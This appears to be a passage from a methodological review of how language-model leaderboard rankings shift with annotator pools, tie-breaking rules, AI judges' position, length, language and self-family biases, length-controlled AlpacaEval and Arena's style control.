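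Geva and colleagues then removed all items by five less prolific writers from the training data and tested BERT on those items. They did this with five such groups per dataset. For every group on OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Each group had written only about 45 to 130 items, so the size of any single drop is uncertain. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

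A model may score low on one writer's items only because that person writes hard questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's items into the training data and tested BERT on the rest. If the items were just hard, the added training data should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most prolific writers, so BERT was evidently learning the writers' habits. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test items.

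The study covered only one model, so it can't show whether writers affect a ranking. Most current models also aren't trained on a benchmark's own training set, but a developer could gain the same advantage by buying training data from people who also write test items.

If a benchmark records who wrote each item, anyone can check whether a model's lead depends on one writer by splitting the results by writer. Suppose model A leads model B by 2 points on 1,000 items, and one person wrote 240 of them. If A leads by 12 points on that person's items, it trails by (0.24 × 12 − 2)/0.76, or about 1.2 points, on the rest. A's overall lead then comes from one writer's items, but it may still be deserved, since that writer may cover a topic A is good at. The error bars should also reflect variation between writers. An analyst can estimate this by repeatedly drawing a random set of writers, with all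 their items, and recalculating the lead.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same outputs

The most direct test of how the choice of labellers affects rankings uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between the outputs of six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of outputs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field.

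*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared labels from a pool of experts and a pool of crowdworkers. People within a pool often disagreed, and the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the items. The main analysis therefore covers only the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these items, including cases where one pool called a tie, and they chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 items.

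Jha repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts with human votes on answers from six other models. The benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts had voted on some of the same pairs of answers. Among the 246 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels for 30.5% and chose opposite winners for 8.5%.

Yet the two pools ranked the six models in the same order in both datasets. Disagreements between the pools can cancel out in the average when they go in opposite directions, just as the effects of items that favour different model families can.

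The 9.2% also includes ordinary disagreement between individuals. If the pools don't differ and an item gets two votes for A and two for B, both votes for A will come from the same pool a third of the time. So for every item with opposite unanimous pools, we would expect about two on which each pool splits between A and B. Fewer splits than that would be evidence of a real difference between experts and crowdworkers, but Jha doesn't report this comparison.

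Individual labels matter even when the ranking stays the same, because researchers use them to train models and to check AI judges. A judge's measured agreement with people therefore depends partly on who supplied the labels.

### Splitting the ties

On the other 72% of MultiPref items, at least one pool was split. A split between two people leaves no majority, so the analyst needs a rule to choose the pool's label. Suppose one expert votes for A and one for B, while both crowdworkers vote for B. If the analyst labels a pool A whenever either member chose A, the pools have opposite winners. If the analyst favours B in the same way, the pools agree. If the analyst counts every split as a tie, the labels differ but the winners aren't opposite.

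Jha tried several such rules on all 10,461 items.

| Order of preference when a pool is split | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Always a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The same votes can therefore give a rate of opposite winners between 2.5% and 29.8%. Under the last rule, Kendall's tau between the two pools' rankings falls to 0.47. Reversing that rule does not change the ranking, and Jha attributes the difference to votes for the output labelled B outnumbering votes for A by 1.78 to 1. The ranking changes because of the rule, so the change is not evidence that experts and crowdworkers prefer different models.

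How ties are counted can also affect a ranking from a single pool of annotators. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) scored the MT-Bench models under six rules for converting votes into credit. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 Turbo under five of them, by 0.847 to 0.840 when a tie counted as half a win. When a tie counted as a full win, GPT-3.5 Turbo led by 0.939 to 0.930. The two models had close scores under most of the rules, and the other four models kept their places under all six.

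### Why an unchanged ranking of six models is weak evidence

A ranking can survive a change of annotators simply because the models are far apart. To find out how far apart they need to be, Jha measured how much each model's win rate changed between experts and crowdworkers. The changes ranged from −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two models swap places if the difference between their changes is larger than the gap between them and in the right direction. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. If it follows a normal distribution, two models that are g points apart swap with probability

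p = 1 − Φ(g/2.6),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Models 0.8 points apart have a 38% chance of swapping, and models 4.3 points apart have a 5% chance.

Jha then imagined larger leaderboards with evenly spaced models and the same gap of about 20 points between the best and worst. A leaderboard of K models has K − 1 neighbouring pairs. If each pair swaps independently with probability p, the chance that at least one swaps is 1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1).

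| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair of neighbours swaps | Chance that at least one model changes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

With 20 models, the ranking would almost certainly change, but under the same assumptions only about 13 of the 190 pairs would switch order, which gives a tau of about 0.86. The top two models would swap about a third of the time, which matters more to someone choosing between them.

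These probabilities are rough because Jha assumes that the pool affects each model independently and by normally distributed amounts, and estimates the size of the effect from only six models. Even if the assumption holds, the true standard deviation of a model's change could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.7 points. Some of this variation is also due to chance. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, and at the observed rate of disagreement, random differences between labels would shift a win rate by about one point even if the two pools had the same tastes.

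Jha supports the extrapolation by noting that at least one model changed place in 28% of random resamples of the MultiPref items, which matches the formula's 0.28 for six models. This match looks like a coincidence, because the formula assumes equal gaps of 4.0 points. The actual gaps are 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5, and with those the formula gives about 0.62. Resampling also keeps the same two groups of annotators, so it can't show what a new group would do. Models with close scores are still at risk of swapping places, and real leaderboards tend to have many of them.

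### Three annotators and eight models

When the panel is very small, the ranking can depend on a single person. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited a benchmark they had built, in which eight language models expressed the emotion of a Bangla sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated how well each model's emojis fitted 290 sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5.

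Each annotator's ratings give a ranking of the models. Kendall's tau between these rankings was −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00 for the three pairs of annotators, so they essentially did not agree on which models were better. Gemma 3 27B had the highest average rating, 3.67, and Grok 4 Fast had the lowest, 3.33. Leaving out one annotator put Claude 3 Haiku first, and leaving out another put Mistral Large first and Claude 3 Haiku last.

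A conventional significance test doesn't reveal this problem. It averages the three ratings for each sentence and treats the 290 sentences as the sample. By that test, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. But the test only assesses whether these three annotators would prefer the same model on other sentences. Assessing whether other annotators would prefer it too requires treating the annotators as the sample, and there are only three.

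Suppose three annotators' average score differences between model A and model B are 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2 points. The mean is 0.3, but with three such different values the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.4. When Sadab and Sakhawat tested the models this way, none of the 28 pairs differed significantly.

More sentences would not help. Sadab and Sakhawat measure how reliably the design can rank the models with the formula

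reliability = S / (S + D/r + I/n + E/(n × r)),

where r is the number of annotators and n the number of sentences. S is the variance between the models' true average ratings, and D measures how much annotators disagree about the models. I measures how much the models' relative quality varies between sentences, and E is the remaining noise. A larger n shrinks I/n and E/(n × r) but leaves D/r as it is.

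The design has a reliability of 0.34. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that 27 annotators would raise it to 0.8, a common standard, while three annotators could not reach 0.8 with any number of sentences. Even 27 may be too few, because the true differences between the eight models could be smaller than the calculation assumes. The models' averages differed by less than the annotators' disagreement alone would typically produce.

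### What the mixed model separates

The order on the average rating closely followed the number of emojis. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the mean number of emojis and the mean rating was 0.90. To estimate the effect of an extra emoji, Sadab and Sakhawat fitted a mixed model:

rating = baseline + sentence effect + annotator effect + slope × number of emojis + noise.

The sentence effect accounts for some sentences getting higher ratings whichever model produced the emojis. The annotator effect accounts for leniency, which varied widely: the annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Leniency alone can't change the ranking when every annotator rates every model, because it raises all the scores equally. With both effects removed, each extra emoji added 0.159 points to the rating. Gemma averaged 4.95 emojis and Grok 2.58, so the predicted difference in their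 ratings is 0.38 points, slightly more than the actual 0.34.

This mixed model gives each annotator a different starting point but assumes that all three reward extra emojis equally. When fitted separately, the slopes differed widely (0.085, −0.024 and 0.329), and one person accounts for most of the effect. The reported standard error of 0.015 describes only this panel. Treating the three slopes as a sample of annotators gives a mean of 0.13 with a standard error of about 0.10, so another panel might not favour longer outputs.

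Sadab and Sakhawat also compared models only on sentences for which both used the same number of emojis, which left 2,599 comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first, and the new order had a rank correlation of only 0.12 with the old one. But a win rate also depends on the opponents. Gemma, Claude and Mistral nearly always used five emojis, so they were mostly compared with each other or with other models' longest outputs. A preference for more emojis is also not necessarily a mistake, since a second emoji can express a second emotion.

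### Error, taste or a faulty item

If one pool of annotators judges less accurately than another, the ranking from the more accurate pool is closer to the truth. Translation is a fairly clear case. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators rate ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations, two of them human, on the same 0-to-6 scale. The crowdworkers ranked the machine system THUNLP first and one of the human translations seventh, while the professionals ranked THUNLP seventh and that human translation second.

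A separate group of professionals, who marked individual errors instead of giving an overall rating, ranked these two in the same places, so the crowdworkers had probably missed mistakes. The order of the machine systems is less certain, because six of the eight average ratings from the professionals fell between 3.97 and 4.03.

Literary writing is different, because readers can disagree without anyone being wrong. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people to compare short passages by AI models and by trained writers, all imitating well-known authors. The judges were 28 readers from graduate writing programmes and 516 general readers with a college education. The trained readers judged the AI passage better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. Both figures differ clearly from 50%, so changing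 the pool of judges reversed the preference, although the comparison was between AI and human writers, not between two models.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, and both pools preferred its passages, in 58% and 70% of comparisons. So the earlier reversal depended on how the AI text was produced. The trained readers agreed with one another more than the general readers did, but they may share a taste learned in the same kind of programme. They had also written the human passages, though nobody judged their own. A literary magazine might reasonably follow the trained readers, and a publisher of popular fiction the general ones.

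Different groups of ordinary users may also prefer different models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and UK. They extended the Bradley-Terry model so that a model's strength can vary with the voter's age, ethnicity and politics:

A's advantage = difference in overall strength + difference in group adjustments.

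A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Some of these shifts are due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to distinguish. Participants also chose their own topics, so if older people asked more about health, a model could rank lower with them because of its medical answers rather than their tastes.

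*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) also cannot fully separate differences in annotators' preferences from differences in the topics they discussed. It covers 1,500 people from many countries, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall. The analysis used equal numbers of three broad kinds of conversation, but this removes only part of the difference in topics. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four or so shown.

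Low agreement among annotators doesn't by itself mean that demographic groups differ. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) examined a set of toxicity ratings and a set of chatbot safety ratings with about equally low agreement. Age strongly predicted the toxicity ratings, but demographic information predicted little about the safety ratings.

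Annotators sometimes disagree because of the item they are labelling. In HealthBench, physicians judge whether an AI answer to a health question meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that they disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked information. They disagreed on 13.4% when the medical evidence was uncertain, about the same as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). Adding the missing information should therefore reduce disagreement, but ambiguous or missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

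Individual leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the HealthBench labels, compared with 22.1% in the emoji ratings. Personal standards probably affect yes-or-no judgements less than ratings on a five-point scale. Borgohain and Mariathas did not rank any models, so the effect of the remaining disagreement on model comparisons is unknown.

Statistical methods for combining labels can't show which disagreements are errors. The method in *STABLEVAL* estimates how often each annotator gives each label to outputs of a given true quality, then gives more weight to the more reliable annotators. On MT-Bench, the resulting ranking was the same as under majority vote and changed less when some annotators were left out. But the method assumes that every output has one correct quality level, so it will tend to treat annotators with minority tastes as unreliable. A more stable ranking may therefore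 just reflect the majority's preferences more consistently, and Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that such models could hide minority views.

No pool of annotators is therefore correct for every purpose. A claim's target population includes people as well as tasks, so testing whether users prefer model A requires annotators who resemble those users. Testing whether A translates more accurately requires annotators who can recognise a mistranslation.

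### Datasets that cannot be checked

Comparing two pools of annotators requires items that both have labelled and a record of who gave each label. Many datasets lack one or the other. Jha had hoped to include PRISM, but it has only one participant per conversation, so no two people rated the same outputs. Another candidate, HelpSteer2, contains only combined scores for each response, without annotator identities. Some public leaderboards also lack identities because their voters are anonymous.

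*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) found that 17 of 29 papers introducing question-answering benchmarks with human annotators gave no demographic information about the annotators. None of the 29 gave the annotators' age, gender or ethnicity.

Builders could make the check possible by having both pools label a shared subset of items and releasing every label with an anonymous annotator code. At least three people from each pool should label each item, since half of the expert pairs in MultiPref disagreed, so a tie-breaking rule decided the result. A similar code for each item's writer would let others split the results by writer.

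## Judge studies: systematic preferences of AI graders

Hiring people to compare outputs is slow and expensive, so many evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs. A judge may favour the answer shown first, longer answers, answers in a certain language or answers from its own model family. To isolate one of these preferences, researchers try to change only the relevant factor (order, length, language or judge).

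A preference distorts a ranking only if it helps one model more than another. A preference for the first answer mostly cancels out when every model appears first equally often. Preferences for longer answers or for models from the judge's own family don't cancel out this way, because they can favor the same model regardless of order.

### Position: swapping the two answers

To test for a position preference, researchers show the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, its choices follow position and don't favor either model.

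*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, presenting each pair in both orders. On average, the judges picked whichever answer was shown first both times for 15.0% of pairs, and whichever was shown second both times for 4.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the same verdict after 86.8% of the swaps, but the small model Qwen2.5-7B did so after only 31.1%.

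Random inconsistency causes some reversals too. If a judge has no position preference and picks answer A with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four open model families reversed 55.4% of their verdicts, and that the Gemma judge reversed 78.8%. Both rates are above 50%, so random inconsistency alone can't explain them.

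The position a judge favours can depend on the layout of the prompt. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges compare pairs of news article summaries, with each pair shown in both orders. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs. When the article came after the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the second in both orders for 26% of pairs. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

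Suppose a judge with no position preference would pick A over B 60% of the time. The table adds a position effect to the log-odds of the judge picking whichever answer comes first.

| Position effect | A picked when first | A picked when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 36% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 7% | 52% |

A stays ahead in every row, but its lead shrinks. With one random order per comparison, confirming the lead takes about 30 times as many comparisons in the last row as in the first. Position preference therefore mostly adds noise once the order is random.

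There is an exception when judges follow position only on close calls. Suppose A is slightly better on 60 of 100 prompts and B is much better on the other 40. The judge splits the first 60 evenly and gives B the rest, so B wins 70 to 30. A judge that recognised every small difference would have put A ahead 60 to 40.

Zarei and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by letting judges answer "equal" and having them analyse each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But the judges then named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, which leaves little evidence for ranking similar models.

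### Length: comparing judges with people

People also tend to prefer longer answers, often for good reason, so a judge's preference for length is suspicious only when it is stronger than that of people who saw the same answers.

In PRIMEAPE, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people chose it in 60.2%. For overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer 0.2 percentage points less often than people when the lengths differed by under 25%, but 9.1 points more often when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

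These figures don't completely isolate the effect of length, because longer answers also differ in content. The human labels are also noisy, since one person labelled each comparison and a second only reviewed the result.

A judge's preference for longer answers can change how models rank if some models usually write more than others. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that AI judges of spoken answers favoured the longer answer when people had called a tie. This bias barely affected the ranking of systems, partly because ties made up only about 20% of the data and partly because no particular system benefited.

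### Language: grading the same content

Answers in different languages usually differ in quality, so researchers give judges translations of the same answers. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, using 23 languages, four prompted judges and four reward models (models trained to output a score). On a scale from 1 to 5, the prompted judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest scores, while Italian, French and Spanish received some of the lowest. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher.

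The researchers then applied one acceptance threshold to all languages, set so that about half of the answers would pass. With the reward models, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. For two newer prompted judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, the largest differences were 14 to 33 points. Most evaluators could still pick the better of two answers in the same language, often more than 90% of the time, because leniency toward a language raises both scores.

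If all models answer the same questions in the same languages, they share most of this error. It can change their ranking if one model is tested mainly in Hindi and another in English, or if one model replies in English to Hindi questions. Subtracting each language's average score reduced the differences in acceptance by 60.9% on average, but some error remained because it varied from item to item.

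Direct comparisons can show the opposite preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave judges a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, one in English and one in another language, then swapped the languages. With English questions, judges were mostly more accurate when the correct answer was in English, showing that they favoured English. With questions in the other language, some judges favoured that language instead. The text's predictability to the judge explained only part of the effect.

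Correcting for bias in one kind of grading may therefore worsen bias in another. If an evaluator lowers Hindi scores because judges are lenient when they grade single answers, the same adjustment could add to a preference for English in direct comparisons. Neither study tested how language preferences change model rankings.

### Self-preference: the same answer under different judges

A judge may give its own answers the highest scores because they are the best answers. It is fairer to compare how different judges score the same answers.

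Awuni and colleagues had models from four families judge answers from all four. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the wins, compared with 54.4% from the other judges. Yi judges gave Yi answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the others. The same-family advantage was 7.6 points in both cases.

The more obvious measure, how much a judge prefers its own family's answers to those of other families, is confounded by answer quality. Across the four families, it correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the answers. It gave a preference of 16 points for Qwen, which wrote the strongest answers, and about zero for Yi, which wrote the weakest. With the answers held fixed, judges favored their own families by 3.4 to 8.4 points, with an average of 6.7.

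On comparisons where two human annotators agreed in blind labeling, adding their verdicts to the statistical model left the same-family effect about the same. Adjusting for how predictable the text was to each judge reduced the effect by 61%, so familiarity may explain more of it.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote them. All eight judges favoured their own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher, on average, than the other judges did. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

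Both studies somewhat overstate the preference because the outside judges also favour their own models, which pushes down the answer being measured. If all judges have the same preference, the measured value is a third too high with four families and a seventh too high with eight models. Correcting for this would lower the averages from 6.7 to about 5.0 points and from 1.22 to about 1.07 positions.

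Ansari and colleagues found the preference even in blind rankings, and revealing who wrote each text slightly reduced it. Some judges don't favour related models. Compared with people and unrelated judges, GPT-4o-mini in PRIMEAPE favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of an older GPT-4 by 7.0.

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it to grade. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes controlling for this by comparing how often the judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer by a similarly capable model. This method counts only the excess as self-preference.

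A preference of several points can reverse the order of models with nearly equal scores. Awuni and colleagues compared the 6.7-point preference they found with score gaps on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's. The preference was larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten, but the researchers did not rerank the leaderboard.

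Models further apart in quality may keep their order when the judge changes. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) ranked five models with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges and got the same order each time. But Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 15.1 points when Claude was the judge, by 7.7 when GPT-4 was, and by 2.0 when Mistral Large was. If Claude's lead had been a few points smaller under every judge, Mistral Large would have ranked itself above Claude.

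Using judges from several model families spreads out the judges' preference for their own family, but it still favors the families on the panel over those left out. A model that writes the test as well as judging it can gain a further advantage.

### Agreement with crowdworkers and experts

Developers often justify using an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Jha ran three open models as judges on the MultiPref comparisons to see how much that figure depends on which people are asked. The judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. The gap was largest for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which agreed with the crowdworkers on 53.8% of items and with the experts on 46.9%.

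These figures cover only items on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, which excludes the 24% to 45% of verdicts that the judges reversed. When Jha included all items, the differences fell to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three intervals reached zero.

It is unclear why the judges agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts. Jha suggests that developers may have trained the judges on crowdworkers' preferences, but could not check this. Noisier expert labels could also lower any judge's agreement with experts. Jha rejected this explanation because the judges with the fewest reversals leaned least towards the crowdworkers, though three judges are too few to settle the question.

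Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six MultiPref models in the same order, so this lean hasn't been shown to reverse a ranking.

### Estimating a preference and setting it to zero

Instead of replacing a judge, an analyst can estimate its preferences from the verdicts and remove them. The first step is to record the order of the answers, their lengths and the judge's family for each comparison. The next is to add these to the Bradley-Terry model:

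log-odds that A beats B = a − b + p × position + l × length difference + f × family difference.

Here a and b are the models' strengths. Position is +1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. The length difference is A's length minus B's, in standard deviations. The family difference is +1 if only A belongs to the judge's family, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Fitting the model estimates the strengths and the effects p, l and f together. The analyst then sets the three effects to zero and compares the models on a − b alone.

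Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a typical comparison (log-odds of 0.41) and its answer is one standard deviation longer than B's. If the fitted length effect is 0.5, then a − b is 0.41 − 0.5 = −0.09. With answers of equal length, A's chance of winning falls to 48%, so B ranks higher.

This works only if the length difference varies between prompts. If A's answers were always exactly 200 words longer, the verdicts would fit a stronger A and a judge with no length preference as well as a weaker A and a judge with a large one. More comparisons with the same 200-word difference would not distinguish these two explanations.

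### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The first well-known correction of this kind was for AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The original win rates were easy to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its standard answers was 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it was 64.3%.

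They fitted a logistic model with terms for the model, the length difference and the difficulty of each instruction. The length term levels off, so going from 1,000 to 1,100 extra words matters less than the first 100. They then set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted win probabilities across all instructions.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
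|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Snorkel's version of Mistral | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

The Snorkel model originally led Claude 3 Opus by 5.9 points but trailed it by 10.4 after the correction. Both gaps are larger than the usual sampling noise for 805 instructions, but the second also depends on whether the correction is right. Guanaco-13B's fall of 12 places means much less, because its win rate changed by only half a point.

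The correction also made the scores harder to manipulate. After it, the baseline's win rate was 41.9% with the concise prompt and 51.6% with the detailed prompt. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena's voters may also favour long answers, and Arena has its own adjustment for style.

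Dubois and colleagues found a way to exploit the length correction. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The original win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%, because the fitted model attributed the losses to length. Penalising large length effects in the fit reduced this to 12.2%. The shortened answers were bad, so even with the penalty the correction removed a real difference in quality.

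### The corrected MT-Bench ranking

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) corrects for position, length and model-family biases at once. It fits a statistical model to pairwise verdicts and single-answer scores from MT-Bench, weighting both equally.

| Preference | Estimate (log-odds) | Chance of winning for the favoured one of two equal answers | Printed 95% interval |
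|---|---|---|---|
| Second position | 0.165 | 54% | includes zero |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.163 | 54% | 0.058 to 0.268 |
| Judge's own family | 0.411 | 60% | none given |

The corrected and uncorrected rankings have a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so about 10% of model pairs changed order. The paper doesn't report how many models it ranked or which reversals exceed sampling noise.

Position could matter here because the order was unbalanced. Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while LLaMA-13B mostly appeared first. The paper estimates the position effect at −0.165, where negative values favour the second answer, and prints an interval from −0.253 to +0.076. The upper limit is probably a misprint for −0.076, which would make the interval symmetrical and agree with the paper's claim of significance.

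The family estimate has a more serious problem if GPT-4 was the only judge. Katoch and colleagues describe the verdicts as GPT-4's, although they also report variation between judges. With GPT-4 alone, its preference for OpenAI models can't be separated from their real strength, because both would raise the same models' scores in every comparison. The fitting method's penalty on large values would then largely determine how much of the advantage counts as bias.

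Surprisingly, the corrections also moved models from the judge's provider up the most, although removing a preference for them should move them down relative to the others. The position and length corrections could have outweighed this effect, but the paper reports only the combined change. It also doesn't test whether the corrected ranking agrees better with human votes. The tau of 0.80 shows only that the choice of statistical model affects the ranking, not that the correction improves it.

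### When an answer is longer because it is better

The main objection to correcting for length is that an answer may be longer because it explains more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* found that length affects verdicts through the amount of information in an answer, which many users would count as quality. If model A writes more because it covers cases that B misses, setting the length effect to zero removes credit that A deserves. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the goal is to compare models as if their answers were the same length.

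One way to test whether a judge rewards length or information is to change an answer's length without changing its facts, since verdicts alone can't separate the two. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, with no new facts. It also tested pairs in which the shorter answer was incomplete. A judge that favours length alone would prefer the longer answer in both tests, while one that favours quality would prefer it only in the second. The Claude judge slightly disfavoured padding and chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

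Another way is to have the models rewrite their answers to the same length. Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 articles and then revise each summary to about a tenth of the article's length. The revisions cut the average difference in length from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins, among comparisons that had a winner, fell from 74% to 57%. But the revisions may also have removed facts from the longer summaries or added them to the shorter ones. Since no people graded either version, the lower win rate could mean that the judges stopped rewarding length or that the summaries became more equal in quality.

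Grading by experts who do not know which model wrote each answer would help separate these explanations. The experts should check the facts and list what is missing instead of giving only an overall preference. If they favour the original longer summaries but not the revised ones, the extra length probably carried useful information.

An analyst could then remove only the part of the judge's length preference that the experts don't share. In the earlier example, the judge's length effect was 0.5, and removing all of it put B ahead. If the experts' length effect on the same answers is 0.3, the excess is 0.2. Removing only the excess leaves A with log-odds of 0.21, or a 55% chance of winning, so A keeps its lead.

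## Live leaderboards: which prompts and votes decide the ranking

A live leaderboard lets anyone supply the prompts and the votes. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad". New prompts arrive every day, which makes the test harder to memorise than a fixed one. But nobody designs the mix of prompts or selects the voters, so researchers mostly have to work with what visitors provide.

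### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and puts the strengths on a scale where a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, added an adjustment called style control. It records how much the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and list items, and removes the estimated effect of these differences, much like the length correction for AI judges. With the adjustment, Arena reported, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. In 2025 the operators tried a version that also covers emojis and emotional tone, described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

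LMArena still computes its rankings with a Bradley-Terry model that has extra terms for style, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Since late 2025, it has given each model a raw rank and a rank spread, the range of ranks that the error bars allow. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the operators have published the ranking code and a fraction of the votes, and they list only models that the public can use.

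As with the length correction, whether style control removes a bias depends on what the ranking is meant to measure. Visitors' liking for tidy lists belongs in a ranking of which model they prefer, but it mostly adds error to a ranking of whose answers have better content.

### What visitors ask

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, audited 135,634 votes that Arena collected on 53 models between April and July 2025. A language model summarised the topic of each prompt, a clustering program sorted the summaries into 400 clusters, and a second language model and the researchers arranged these into 53 broader groups.

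About 30% of the prompts were about programming and software development. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and visitors still picked a winner on 79% of them. The question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" appeared 205 times with small changes in wording.

The greetings and the strawberry question are odd but can't distort the ranking much. A thousand greetings are less than 1% of the votes, so a model that won all of its greetings instead of half would raise its overall win rate by less than half a percentage point. The programming share matters far more, because the models' ranking changes with the topic. Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate within each group and compared these rankings with the overall one.

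| Prompt group | Rank correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | over 0.93 each |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web frontend | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

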